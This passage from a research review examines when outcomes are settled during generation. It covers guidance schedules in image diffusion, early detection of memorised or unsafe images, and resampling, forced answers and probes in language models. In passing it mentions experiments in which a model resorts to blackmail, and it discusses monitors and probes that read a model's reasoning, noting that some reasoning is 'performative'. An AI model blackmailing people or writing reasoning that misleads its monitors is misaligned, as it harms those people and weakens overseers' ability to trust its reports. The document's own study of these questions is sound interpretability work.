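Most image generators use *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the program computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference by a chosen weight. This makes the pictures crisper and more faithful to the prompt, but less varied. Developers traditionally applied the same weight at every step.

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) searched for the range of noise levels where guidance helps. They scored the results mainly by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a better match. For the largest model they tested on ImageNet, the best FID improved from 1.81 to 1.40 when they guided only 6 of the 32 steps. With the model's standard spacing, these are steps 18 to 23, just past the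 middle. On a second measure, based on a different image-recognition network, guiding steps 14 to 20 worked best, so the best window depends partly on the measure. Most of the gain on this second measure came from greater variety in the images.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance drove the pictures towards a few "template images" per prompt at high noise and was largely unnecessary at low noise. The best range of noise levels for guidance stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps, so a developer can find it once and reuse it.

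Very noisy steps can account for little of the ordinary variation between images but still have a large effect when altered. In the ImageNet experiments without labels, the first half of generation settled little about the class, yet strong guidance during noisy steps can remove much of the variety from the final images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that switching guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated this harm, which seems to build up over neighbouring steps. Testing steps one at a time could therefore miss a group whose combined effect is large.

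Later work mostly agrees about the early steps but gives the late ones a larger role. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that strong guidance reduces variety in the overall image when applied early and in the details when applied late. In one example, guidance that grew stronger towards the end produced nearly identical cars, with a mean squared difference of 0.0025 between images, compared with 0.0103 under constant guidance. The paper recommends weak guidance at the start and end and strong guidance in the middle.

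*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows how early guidance can lock in an error. Under constant strong guidance, an ambiguous dark patch turned into a fifth cup early and stayed that way. With weaker early guidance, the patch remained vague and later disappeared, leaving four cups.

*Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) removed the guidance and the class label partway through a 20-step run. Removing them after step 12 or 16 gave nearly the same FID as full guidance, while removing them after step 6 gave a noticeably worse FID. This is consistent with the class being mostly settled by step 12, though FID doesn't measure whether each image still shows the requested class.

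A fixed interval may not suit every picture. In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose the guidance weight from the time, the prompt and the current noisy picture. The network did better than hand-made schedules on text-to-image benchmarks, which suggests that the noise level only partly predicts where guidance helps.

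### Gender and other demographic attributes

Li and Chen also noised and denoised 200 portraits that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated for the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". CLIP labelled each person as male or female. Over 80% of the regenerated portraits kept their original gender label with noise up to step 80 of 100, but only about 50% did with noise up to step 84.

With two classes, agreement after complete noising can't fall below 50%, and it is near 50% only if the model draws about as many men as women. The drop therefore covers about 60% of the full range of 50% to 100%. This means that about 60% of the decision, measured as the expected squared change in the outcome probability, happens within 4 of the 100 steps, between 16% and 20% of the way through generation. In this window, the original picture, in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works on, is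 at 16–19% of its strength. This window is closer to the ImageNet transition at 28% than the step counts suggest.

*OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked the image generator FLUX.1 as it drew people of a named nationality. For an Iranian person, signs of age and a beard formed in the first 3 steps and gender at step 7, with little change after step 20. *LightFair* (2025) reports that gender forms late. In its example of a doctor, gender was almost indistinguishable with 70% of the noise time left, and hair and facial features appeared only later. But *LightFair* judged this from partly denoised pictures. In Li and Chen's portraits, gender was already mostly settled with 80% of the noise time left, so an attribute may be mostly settled before a viewer can see it.

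Naming the gender in the prompt leaves another bias in place. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated a man and a woman in the same occupation from the same starting noise. The men were typically doing the job, while the women posed for the camera. The first denoising steps settled the layout that carries this difference, and they tended to fix the gender too. When the researchers switched the gender word after those steps, as few as half of the pictures showed the new gender.

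Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy follows the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions for the first K steps and the requested prompt after that. On four image generators, this removed 79–97% of the gap in posture, gaze, activity and similar features. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender, and computation rose by about a fifth. They chose K separately for each generator, as the largest number of steps that kept the gender sufficiently accurate. So gender can remain undecided after the layout is set, if the early steps don't push towards one gender.

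### Copied training images

Text-to-image models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) detects this from the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, which is the difference that guidance amplifies. It tends to be larger for prompts that trigger copying. The test used 500 prompts that trigger copying in the first version of Stable Diffusion and 2,000 other prompts, with 50 steps per picture.

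At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts, the method caught 76.0% of the memorised ones after a single step, which took about 0.2 seconds. It caught 94.4% when averaging over the first 10 steps and 93.4% when using all 50. When generating four pictures at once, it caught 91.2% after the first step. An older method that compares finished pictures took about 40 seconds for 16 pictures and caught 52.3%.

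Detection works this early because the prompt has almost entirely determined the result. Normally the starting noise strongly influences the layout and colours. With a memorised prompt, nearly every starting noise leads to the same picture, so p_0 is close to 1 and the first step only makes this measurable. The late collapse that Biroli and colleagues predict applies to a model that still has to settle on one training image during generation. Wen and colleagues also reduced copying by adjusting the numerical form of the prompt until the difference at the first step was small, which kept the difference smaller at later steps too.

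A 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if copying is rare. If one prompt in a thousand triggers copying, a detector that catches 94.4% of those prompts would have more than nine false alarms in every ten. Partial copies are also harder to detect, because they produce a slightly smaller difference. *Broken Memories* (2026), a later detection study, still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 and prompts with known duplicates in the training data, so these error rates may not apply to current models.

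Ordinary training images leave a much weaker trace. Li and Chen tried to identify them by noising a picture halfway, denoising it ten times and measuring how far the results were from the original. On a CIFAR-10 model, this method identified 2.3% of training images at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 24.5% for the best existing method they tested.

### Unsafe content

Safety filters usually check either the prompt or the finished picture. Several newer detectors check the picture while it forms and stop the run if they find a problem. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the noise that the model predicts, so disguised wording fools it less easily than it fools a prompt filter. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses activations from the early steps, on the grounds that changing the prompt after those steps leaves most of the picture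 unchanged. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reads the activations that guidance already computes at several early checkpoints. It uses safe examples to set its alarm threshold and does not alter the pictures it accepts.

These methods can save computation, but detecting an unsafe picture early doesn't show that the early steps made it unsafe. The detector may only be picking up traces of an explicit prompt, much as a probe can pick up that a question is hard. Finding out when the outcome is settled would require taking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures on only some runs, and restarting those runs from different steps.

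*DifFRACT* (2026) tested removing a concept at selected steps, with cats in place of unsafe content. It used a version of FLUX.1 that generates a picture in four steps and processes text and image in two connected streams. Suppressing the "cat" features in the text stream worked during the first two steps but not the last two. The test was small, with 12 prompts and three starting noises per prompt, and the labellers didn't know which condition they were seeing. As generation proceeded, the text stream had less influence and the image stream carried more of the content. A safety intervention on the text stream would therefore have to come early, but one on the image stream might still work later.

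## Resampling experiments on language models

Re-noising an image and restarting from a saved state can give different results, but Li and colleagues note that the two are equivalent for text written from left to right. A researcher can therefore cut a finished response at any token and let the model continue from there.

### Forking-path analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed this into a full procedure in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and applied it to GPT-3.5. The model first wrote one response, the base path, by always taking its most probable token. At each position, the researchers listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They inserted each token in turn and had the model finish the response 30 times. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers.

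The outcome distribution at that position is the average of the answer frequencies over the inserted tokens, weighted by each token's probability. Suppose a model is asked who the British head of state is and is about to write the current year. It writes "2024" with probability 0.7, after which 95% of continuations answer "King Charles", and "2021" with probability 0.3, after which 5% do. The chance of "King Charles" before this token is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Plotting each answer's chance at every position gives one curve per answer. Analyzing a single response took about a million tokens, which cost about $2, so the study covered only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

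Some of the curves change suddenly. To answer one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", and almost all continuations from there gave the answer as Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967.

GPT-3.5's answer to one physics question was decided near the end. The model had already written an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², one of the options. When it stated the result, it had a 54% chance of starting with a 9 and a 29% chance of starting with an 8. It sampled the 9 and settled on 9.8, so the answer was still open when the reasoning was nearly complete. In other cases, the most likely answer changed at tokens that seem unimportant. In a word problem about electricity, it depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

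To find such changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the outcome distribution at each token was from the one at the start. They fitted straight lines to this distance, allowing breaks between them, and tested whether at least one break was much more probable than none. The share of questions with a break ranged from 0% for tracking a coin through a series of flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was 7% for writing short stories and 43% for MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Each task had 30 questions, so a share of 30%, for example, is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. The method can also miss a switch between two answers if both are equally far from the starting distribution.

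The breaks were most common early in the response for the last-letter task, and in the middle for two sets of mathematical word problems and for questions that require several facts. Three tasks also had many breaks near the end.

The same study estimated how often a run would avoid every token that sharply changes the outcome distribution. The average estimate ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks, which would make sharp changes very common. The coin task casts doubt on these figures, because its estimate was only 20% even though none of its questions had a break. This may be because the paper's formula weights each continuation by its own probability. Random sampling already draws likely continuations more often, so the formula counts their probability twice, and a few of them can dominate an average over 30 continuations.

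The curves are also limited because the base path always takes the most probable token, while the martingale property applies to tokens drawn at random. Along such a path, the chance of an outcome can drift steadily in one direction, so one can't add up the squared changes and compare them with p_0(1 − p_0).

### How many responses have a sharp change

*Forking Fast* repeated the analysis with many more samples, using 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two 8-billion-parameter models. It sampled 200 continuations for each likely next token, at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a model trained to reason at length. The data set totaled 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

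If continuations are independent, the sampling error should fall as one over the square root of their number, so quadrupling the continuations should halve the error. This gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49 for two questions with 1,000 continuations per token, and about −0.48 for the full data set. These slopes support the conclusion that most small fluctuations are noise, while a few sharp jumps are real.

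Most questions had no large jump. The outcome distribution moved by more than 0.15 in total variation distance between neighbouring positions in 35 of the 100 questions, and by more than 0.20 in 21. The paper gives no count for its lowest threshold, 0.10, and does not specify which model the other two counts are for. Some of the 35 may be due to sampling noise. If the chance of an answer stayed at 0.5, two estimates from 200 continuations each would differ by more than 0.15 about once in 370 steps, and by more than 0.20 about once in 16,000.

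For questions without a jump, the prompt may have left little to decide, so the lack of a jump doesn't show that the answer was decided gradually. Some jumps may also have little to do with the answer. In one example from the reasoning model, the jump came where continuations stopped reaching any answer within the experiment's 1,536-token limit.

Sampling at fewer positions saves compute but can miss the jumps. With 30 continuations per position, the average error near a jump was 0.07 when Bigelow and colleagues sampled every 4 tokens and 0.16 when they sampled every 16. They also developed a statistical method that smooths the curve between jumps, which cuts compute to about an eighth with little loss of accuracy overall but gives no benefit around the largest jumps.

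Li and colleagues tested more questions at fewer positions. They took 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, cut each response at various fractions of its length and drew 100 continuations per cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Sampling error can't explain rises this large. However, each rise is measured across a whole slice of the response, so it may be the sum of many small changes.

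Responses with a window were less accurate than those without one, for every model on every benchmark. The gap was 36 to 46 percentage points on MATH and 3 to 73 points on the other benchmarks. This doesn't show that windows cause errors. The chance of the original answer can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5 just before, so windows appear when the model is unsure or when a run ends in an answer that the model doesn't usually give. One would expect more errors in both cases.

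### Which sentences matter

Models that reason at length often write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) split this reasoning into sentences, which take less compute to test than tokens and are easier to interpret. They mainly studied a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, on ten MATH problems that it solved in 25–75% of attempts. For each problem they used one correct and one incorrect solution, and these solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

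Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's effect on the model's answer by comparing two sets of 100 continuations. One set starts just after the sentence. The other starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence in its place. The comparison shows little if the new sentence means the same as the old one, so they keep only the continuations in the second set whose new sentence differs enough in meaning, as judged by a separate model. They then compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers and call the result counterfactual importance.

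This score is closer to the effect of forcing a different step than to a step's share of the ordinary variation. For a sentence that the model almost always writes, the score is computed from only a few continuations, so it will be noisy.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and revisit earlier work, had the most influence on the answer on average. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but had less influence. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The model first headed towards 20, the result of counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, and its chance of success declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of the correct answer, 19, rose steeply at that point, before the model had started converting.

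Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Some attention components, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These sentences tend to state a plan, express doubt or check a result. In a third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

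The three methods agree only weakly. Both attention methods had a rank correlation of about 0.2 with the resampling results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Bogdan and colleagues regard this as substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and the resampling scores contain noise. They also acknowledge that a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and that blocking attention creates a condition that never occurs in normal use. The case for planning sentences therefore depends mostly on the resampling, which covers 20 solutions to problems chosen because their outcomes vary.

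### Next-token entropy as a shortcut

Resampling is expensive, whereas a language model computes next-token probabilities anyway. Their entropy is high where several tokens are about equally likely, and researchers often use it to find decision points. (A later section covers training methods that concentrate on high-entropy tokens.)

The entropy of the next token limits how much a step can decide. Measured by KL divergence, the expected change in the outcome distribution at one step can't exceed that entropy, because a token can't carry more information about the outcome than it contains in total. A step where the model is almost certain of the next token therefore can't account for much of the decision in ordinary runs. High entropy makes a large change possible but doesn't guarantee one. A choice between two equally likely tokens has enough entropy to settle a yes-or-no question, but it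 may also have no effect on the outcome.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) give an example of such a harmless choice in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*. They trained a model to judge whether two numbers in a company's report refer to the same fact. At one high-entropy position, the two most likely tokens were "company" and "company's". They therefore use entropy only to select five candidate positions per response. At each position, they try three alternative tokens and sample ten continuations from each. They count the position as a fork if more than half of the continuations from any one alternative change the final answer.

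In this test, the forks of a model trained on written-out reasoning were often words related to the task, such as "different" or "annual". A model trained only by reinforcement learning had more forks at words like "but" and "if".

The test should filter out many harmless synonyms, but Pang and colleagues show this in only one case and give no error rate. The test also has no baseline, because it doesn't measure how often the answer would change after the original token. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 40% of random runs, and the response under study says "yes". About 60% of continuations from an early position will then end in "no", so even a choice between synonyms would count as a fork. The test also can't find decision points outside the five candidates.

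A comparison in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) raises further doubts about the shortcut. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens, always taking the most probable one. The program then picks one position in this text, draws 32 continuations from it and takes a majority vote on the answer. In a small test on 30 competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did no better when the program branched at an uncertain position than at a confident one. Its accuracy was 86.0% when branching at the position with the highest entropy, at the one with the lowest score on the paper's own confidence measure, and at the one with the highest score on that measure.

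The confidence measure appears to be inverted. It averages the log probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, and this average is lowest when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other nine then have very large negative log probabilities. As printed, the formula therefore makes the program branch where the model is most certain, although Al-Khalili and colleagues describe these as the points of lowest confidence.

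### Branching early or late

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) track entropy over whole responses. Their *branching factor* is the effective number of plausible next tokens, so a model that always chose among three equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 3. The branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, and it is two to five times lower in models trained to act as assistants than in their base models.

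The fall also occurs when the prompt consists of random characters, so it doesn't by itself show that an answer is becoming fixed. It can also reverse. In a small test, the researchers gave models a task and a partial plan, then a message saying that an event had invalidated part of the plan. The branching factor at the next step was higher than after a message saying that everything was going as expected, especially in models with less assistant training. An agent receives new information throughout its run, so its number of options may rise again late in a trajectory.

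Yang and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's responses to MMLU questions at the 25th or the 200th token and had the model continue from there. Accuracy dropped substantially in both cases. They conclude that a model's output becomes more fixed as it writes, and that anyone who wants several different attempts should branch early.

Branching alone can't have caused this drop. By the martingale property, continuations sampled under the same settings as the original responses are, on average, right as often as those responses, no matter where the researchers cut them. Unless the drop is noise, the two conditions must have differed in some other way, such as the sampling settings, a length limit, or how the researchers selected or scored the original responses.

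Al-Khalili and colleagues instead recommend branching later. They divided their 2,048 tokens into fifths and found that branching in the first or second fifth often gave lower accuracy than drawing all 32 responses from the start, while branching later often gave higher accuracy. But the program chose only one position per question, so each fifth contains different questions, while the baseline is an average over all questions. A fifth with easier questions would therefore look like a good place to branch. Across nine combinations of model and test, the method scored between 4.8 points below and 4.0 points above independent responses.

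The two papers also use "late" differently. The 200th token is late for Yang and colleagues but falls in the first fifth for Al-Khalili and colleagues. Even Al-Khalili and colleagues' last fifth comes early in the full response, which averaged about 21,000 tokens for one of the models, by the paper's counts.

The branching point could still matter under majority voting. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of the right answer at the start, and there is only one wrong answer. One step then raises the chance to 90% or lowers it to 30%, with equal probability. A single continuation is right 60% of the time on average, whether it starts before or after that step. A majority vote among 32 responses is usually right if they are drawn from the start, but only about half the time if they all continue from the same point after the step, because they share its result.

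The effect reverses for a harder question. If the chance of a correct answer starts at 40% and the step changes it to 70% or 10%, a majority vote over samples from the start is usually wrong, while a vote over samples taken after the step is right about half the time. The best place to branch therefore depends on the question, and neither paper supports a general rule that branching early or late is better.

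### Fork tokens in text diffusion models

In masked diffusion models, the order in which blanks are filled can change which token decides the outcome. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec et al., 2026) defines a fork token as a position whose value sharply limits what the finished text can mean. In the paper's example, a model writes a short program that could use either of two libraries, `numpy` or `statistics`. The fork is the library name at the top of the program, where both options are plausible.

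Programs usually start by filling in the positions where the model is most confident. Here those positions are further down in the code, and the tokens there already imply one of the two libraries. The choice is therefore made before the program reaches the fork, so someone who looked for uncertainty at the fork would find none and might conclude that the choice never existed.

According to Olausson and colleagues, an earlier study by Ni and others found that this order produces less varied solutions than filling in the text from left to right. A perfectly consistent model would produce the same texts with the same probabilities in any order, as long as the order didn't depend on the tokens drawn. Olausson and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to overconfidence, meaning that the model predicts the later tokens too confidently, given its own uncertainty about the library. The program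 also reduces variety because it draws a token for every blank and then keeps the draws with the highest probability, so it tends to discard unlikely ones.

Their remedy is to choose positions partly at random, while still favouring confident ones. They tested it on LLaDA and Dream with two mathematics and two programming problem sets, measuring the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. This partly random order nearly matched left-to-right generation, except with Dream on one of the programming sets. A version that fills in several tokens at once took about 4,000 model evaluations to solve 70% of the MATH problems at least once, compared with about 8,000 for left-to-right generation.

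The remedy worked less well on two diffusion models converted from left-to-right models with comparatively little extra training. A completely random order also did poorly on programming, so some preference for confident positions is useful.

### What resampling misses

Resampling measures whether a step changed the chances of an outcome, so it can miss a step that is necessary. Suppose a solution depends on a calculation that the model performs in nearly every run. If a researcher cuts the text just before the calculation and resamples, the model will do the calculation again, and the outcome distribution will stay the same. Bogdan and colleagues filter out similar sentences, but this only partly solves the problem, because the model can write something different first and then do the calculation. Answer forcing can detect such steps because it makes the model answer without repeating them.

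An outcome can also have more than one sufficient cause. For example, a request might involve a weapon and name a private person, either of which would make the model refuse. In one run, the model writes a sentence about the weapon and refuses. If a researcher replaces that sentence, the model writes about the private person instead and still refuses. The sentence about the weapon gets an importance of zero, although it led to the refusal in the original run. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such cases.

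Studying rare outcomes requires very large samples. If a model misbehaves in one continuation out of a thousand, a set of 100 continuations will contain no misbehaviour about 90% of the time. Researchers can still start from a run that ended badly, as in the experiments on blackmail and hinted answers described in a later section.

The number of tokens needed for resampling also grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more places to cut and each continuation is longer. Resampling one solution in *Thought Anchors* takes about 30 million tokens, with 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences and an average of about 2,100 tokens left to write. With the same density of cuts, a run of 100,000 tokens would require about 17 billion, nearly ten times as many as the whole *Forking Fast* data set.

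The Phi-4 team reduced this computation with a binary search. It repeatedly halves a stretch of text and continues only where the chance of success differs between the two ends. The search finds large, lasting changes with little computation, but it can miss a drop followed by a recovery within the same stretch. For agents, a researcher would also have to restore every file, web page and message to its state at the cut before each continuation.

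## Forced answers and probes: when an answer is settled and when it can be read

Answer forcing takes less compute than resampling because each forced answer requires one short completion instead of dozens of full continuations. To force an answer, a researcher cuts the reasoning after a sentence, inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and adds the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then has to complete the answer immediately. Doing this after every sentence gives a sequence of forced answers.

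Forcing and resampling can give completely different results, because forcing also detects calculations that the model performs in nearly every run. Suppose a model multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly in 99% of runs when it can write out its working. Resampling then gives a success rate of about 0.99 from the first token on, but the forced answer is a guess until the model has written down the last sum. Conversely, a forced answer may stay the same over a stretch of reasoning even though many continuations from that stretch would have found a mistake and changed the answer.

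Forced answers also lack the martingale property. Their chance of being right tends to rise when reasoning helps, so their squared changes don't add up to p_0(1 − p_0), and the size of a jump doesn't give its share of the decision. (Later sections cover forced answers to dilemmas about honesty and probes that predict unsafe responses.)

### How often a forced answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task. They report that the answer of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The results differ greatly between tasks:

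| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Queries | Forced answer never changes | Never changes, after smoothing | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1,000 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,000 | 58.6% | 67.0% | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 53.5% | 63.0% | 65% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 500 | 19.4% | 23.5% | 43% |

The last column, which is unsmoothed, covers only queries whose answer changed at least once. With smoothing, a new answer counts only after it has lasted several sentences in a row. This removes many brief flips, and on the numeric problems it reduces the average number of changes from 7.2 to 1.6. It can also remove a real decision, because an answer that first appears in the last sentence or two never lasts long enough to count.

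The 32% seems to be a smoothed figure, since pooling all 3,500 queries gives 31% with smoothing and 37% without. It also depends heavily on the tool-selection queries. When they are excluded, the answer changes at least once in about half of the remaining queries without smoothing. The 760 tokens match the plain average of the four smoothed task averages, which is about 756. That average gives tool selection the same weight as each other task, although only about 12 of its 1,000 queries changed answers at all.

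The paper's title therefore describes tool selection much better than mathematics. When Datta and colleagues made Qwen3-4B answer without any reasoning, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60 points on the numeric problems. On competition problems from 2026, one of the harder tests, the last change in the forced answer came with an average of only 16% of the reasoning left, or 33% after smoothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the forced answer never changed in 39% of queries, but the model got only 5% of the questions right, so a stable forced answer can be a wrong guess that the reasoning never corrects.

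### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the single sentence after which the answer is fixed. They forced the model to answer after each sentence and recorded its confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's first token. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the *commitment boundary*. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test.

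The two studies examined different runs, which helps explain why this result looks different from Datta and colleagues' finding that in most runs the forced answer never changes. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Many of the runs in Datta and colleagues' majority would fail these tests. In the runs that remain, confidence rises by at least 0.5, so there is always a substantial change to locate.

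Every trace also has a boundary by definition. If confidence rose from 0.2 to 0.9 in seventy nearly equal steps, one of them would still be the largest. The evidence for a sharp transition is therefore the ratio of 4.6, which doesn't follow from the definition. It shows that, in runs where reasoning helps a lot, the model usually goes from being unable to give its answer to being able to in one sentence of its reasoning. That sentence may complete a calculation, as in the multiplication example, and other runs may nearly always reach the same result.

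Before the boundary, some traces pass through temporary answers that the model gives with an average confidence of 0.69 and later abandons. Different runs of gpt-oss-20b on the same MATH problem tended to share these answers (median overlap 0.71, where 1 means identical sets) and to reach them at similar relative positions. A run's temporary answers are therefore partly predictable from other runs on the same problem, but this helps little with a problem that is new to the model.

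Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they randomly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5 in either direction, then forced an answer. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers in it, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With 50% of the numbers changed, the rates were 27% and 72%.

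The comparison is uneven because the first condition also deletes everything after the boundary. It therefore can't show whether an intact second half would have repaired a corrupted first half, which we would need to know to judge a model's checking. The second condition shows that the later text can matter, since the answer changed in 28% of runs when half the numbers in that text were wrong, even though the whole calculation up to the boundary was intact.

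Cutting the reasoning short can itself change a model's behaviour. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With reasoning switched off, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. Removing the later part of its reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing that part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the change therefore came from disrupting the normal format of the reasoning, which pushed the model towards its behaviour without reasoning. The content also had some effect, because keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. Studies of forced answers need a similar filler control, especially for cuts near the start, where a model may be answering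 in a mode it would never use in the full run.

### Answers that probes can read early, and answers they can't

A probe reads the model's activations without making the model answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet. They studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Simple probes on a single token's activations performed near chance. The probes that worked combined activations from the whole text so far, giving some tokens more weight than others.

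On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the model's final choice well from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. This difference between the tests was much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probes could predict MMLU answers only later in the reasoning, and in the smallest model their accuracy rose mostly in the second half.

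Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model keeps deliberating in writing after a probe can read its answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. But further checking can still catch an error when the probe's confidence is that high. On a question about Python syntax, the probe's confidence was also 90% until the model wrote that the question concerned a newer version of the language. The reasoning and the probe's prediction then both switched to another option.

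Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's belief shifts a lot. Similarly, Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from these words alone whether an answer is settled.

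*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on twelve tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on the tasks. One task was parity, in which the model has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The smaller model counted the digits one by one. The probe's probability for the right answer was still 0.51 after the third-last and second-last digits, about the same as guessing, and rose to 0.97 after the last digit.

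This is expected, because each digit the model hasn't counted yet can reverse the answer. But if the model rarely miscounts, nearly every run ends in the same answer, so the outcome is settled from the start. This makes parity similar to the multiplication example.

On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues could read something about the answer within the first five tokens, but this reading was usually less accurate than the same model's answers when asked to respond without reasoning. They conclude that it reflects a rough impression rather than a plan. Their other probes supported this view, since they could predict only a few tokens ahead and were mostly poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be.

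### Decisions about actions

For an agent, the outcome may be whether it acts at all. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function or a calendar. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Just before the first reasoning token, AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases.

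Many of these prompts largely determine whether the model will call a tool. One of the two test sets combines requests that match an available tool with requests that don't, so a probe that only detected a mismatch would do well. The main results include no comparison with a classifier given only the prompt text. A stronger test would use prompts on which the same model calls the tool in some runs but not others, and check whether the probe can at least estimate how often the model calls it.

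Mendi and Bent did include a text-only comparison, and found the opposite pattern. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason about whether to speak, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. They also fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning. In that version, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier.

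So a decision can be read before any reasoning, even when the text reveals little about it, but this depends on how developers trained and run the model. The results may differ from those of the tool-calling study because the tasks differ. Whether a tool fits a request is often obvious from the prompt, but Qwen3-8B is very poor at judging when to speak unless it reasons first.

### When a probe reads the next word

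The strongest objection to these probe studies is that a probe may detect an answer the model is about to mention rather than one it has settled on. Models often mention several candidate answers in their reasoning before settling on one. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe trained to find the final answer may pick up this information, so it can be accurate even if the model has not yet decided.

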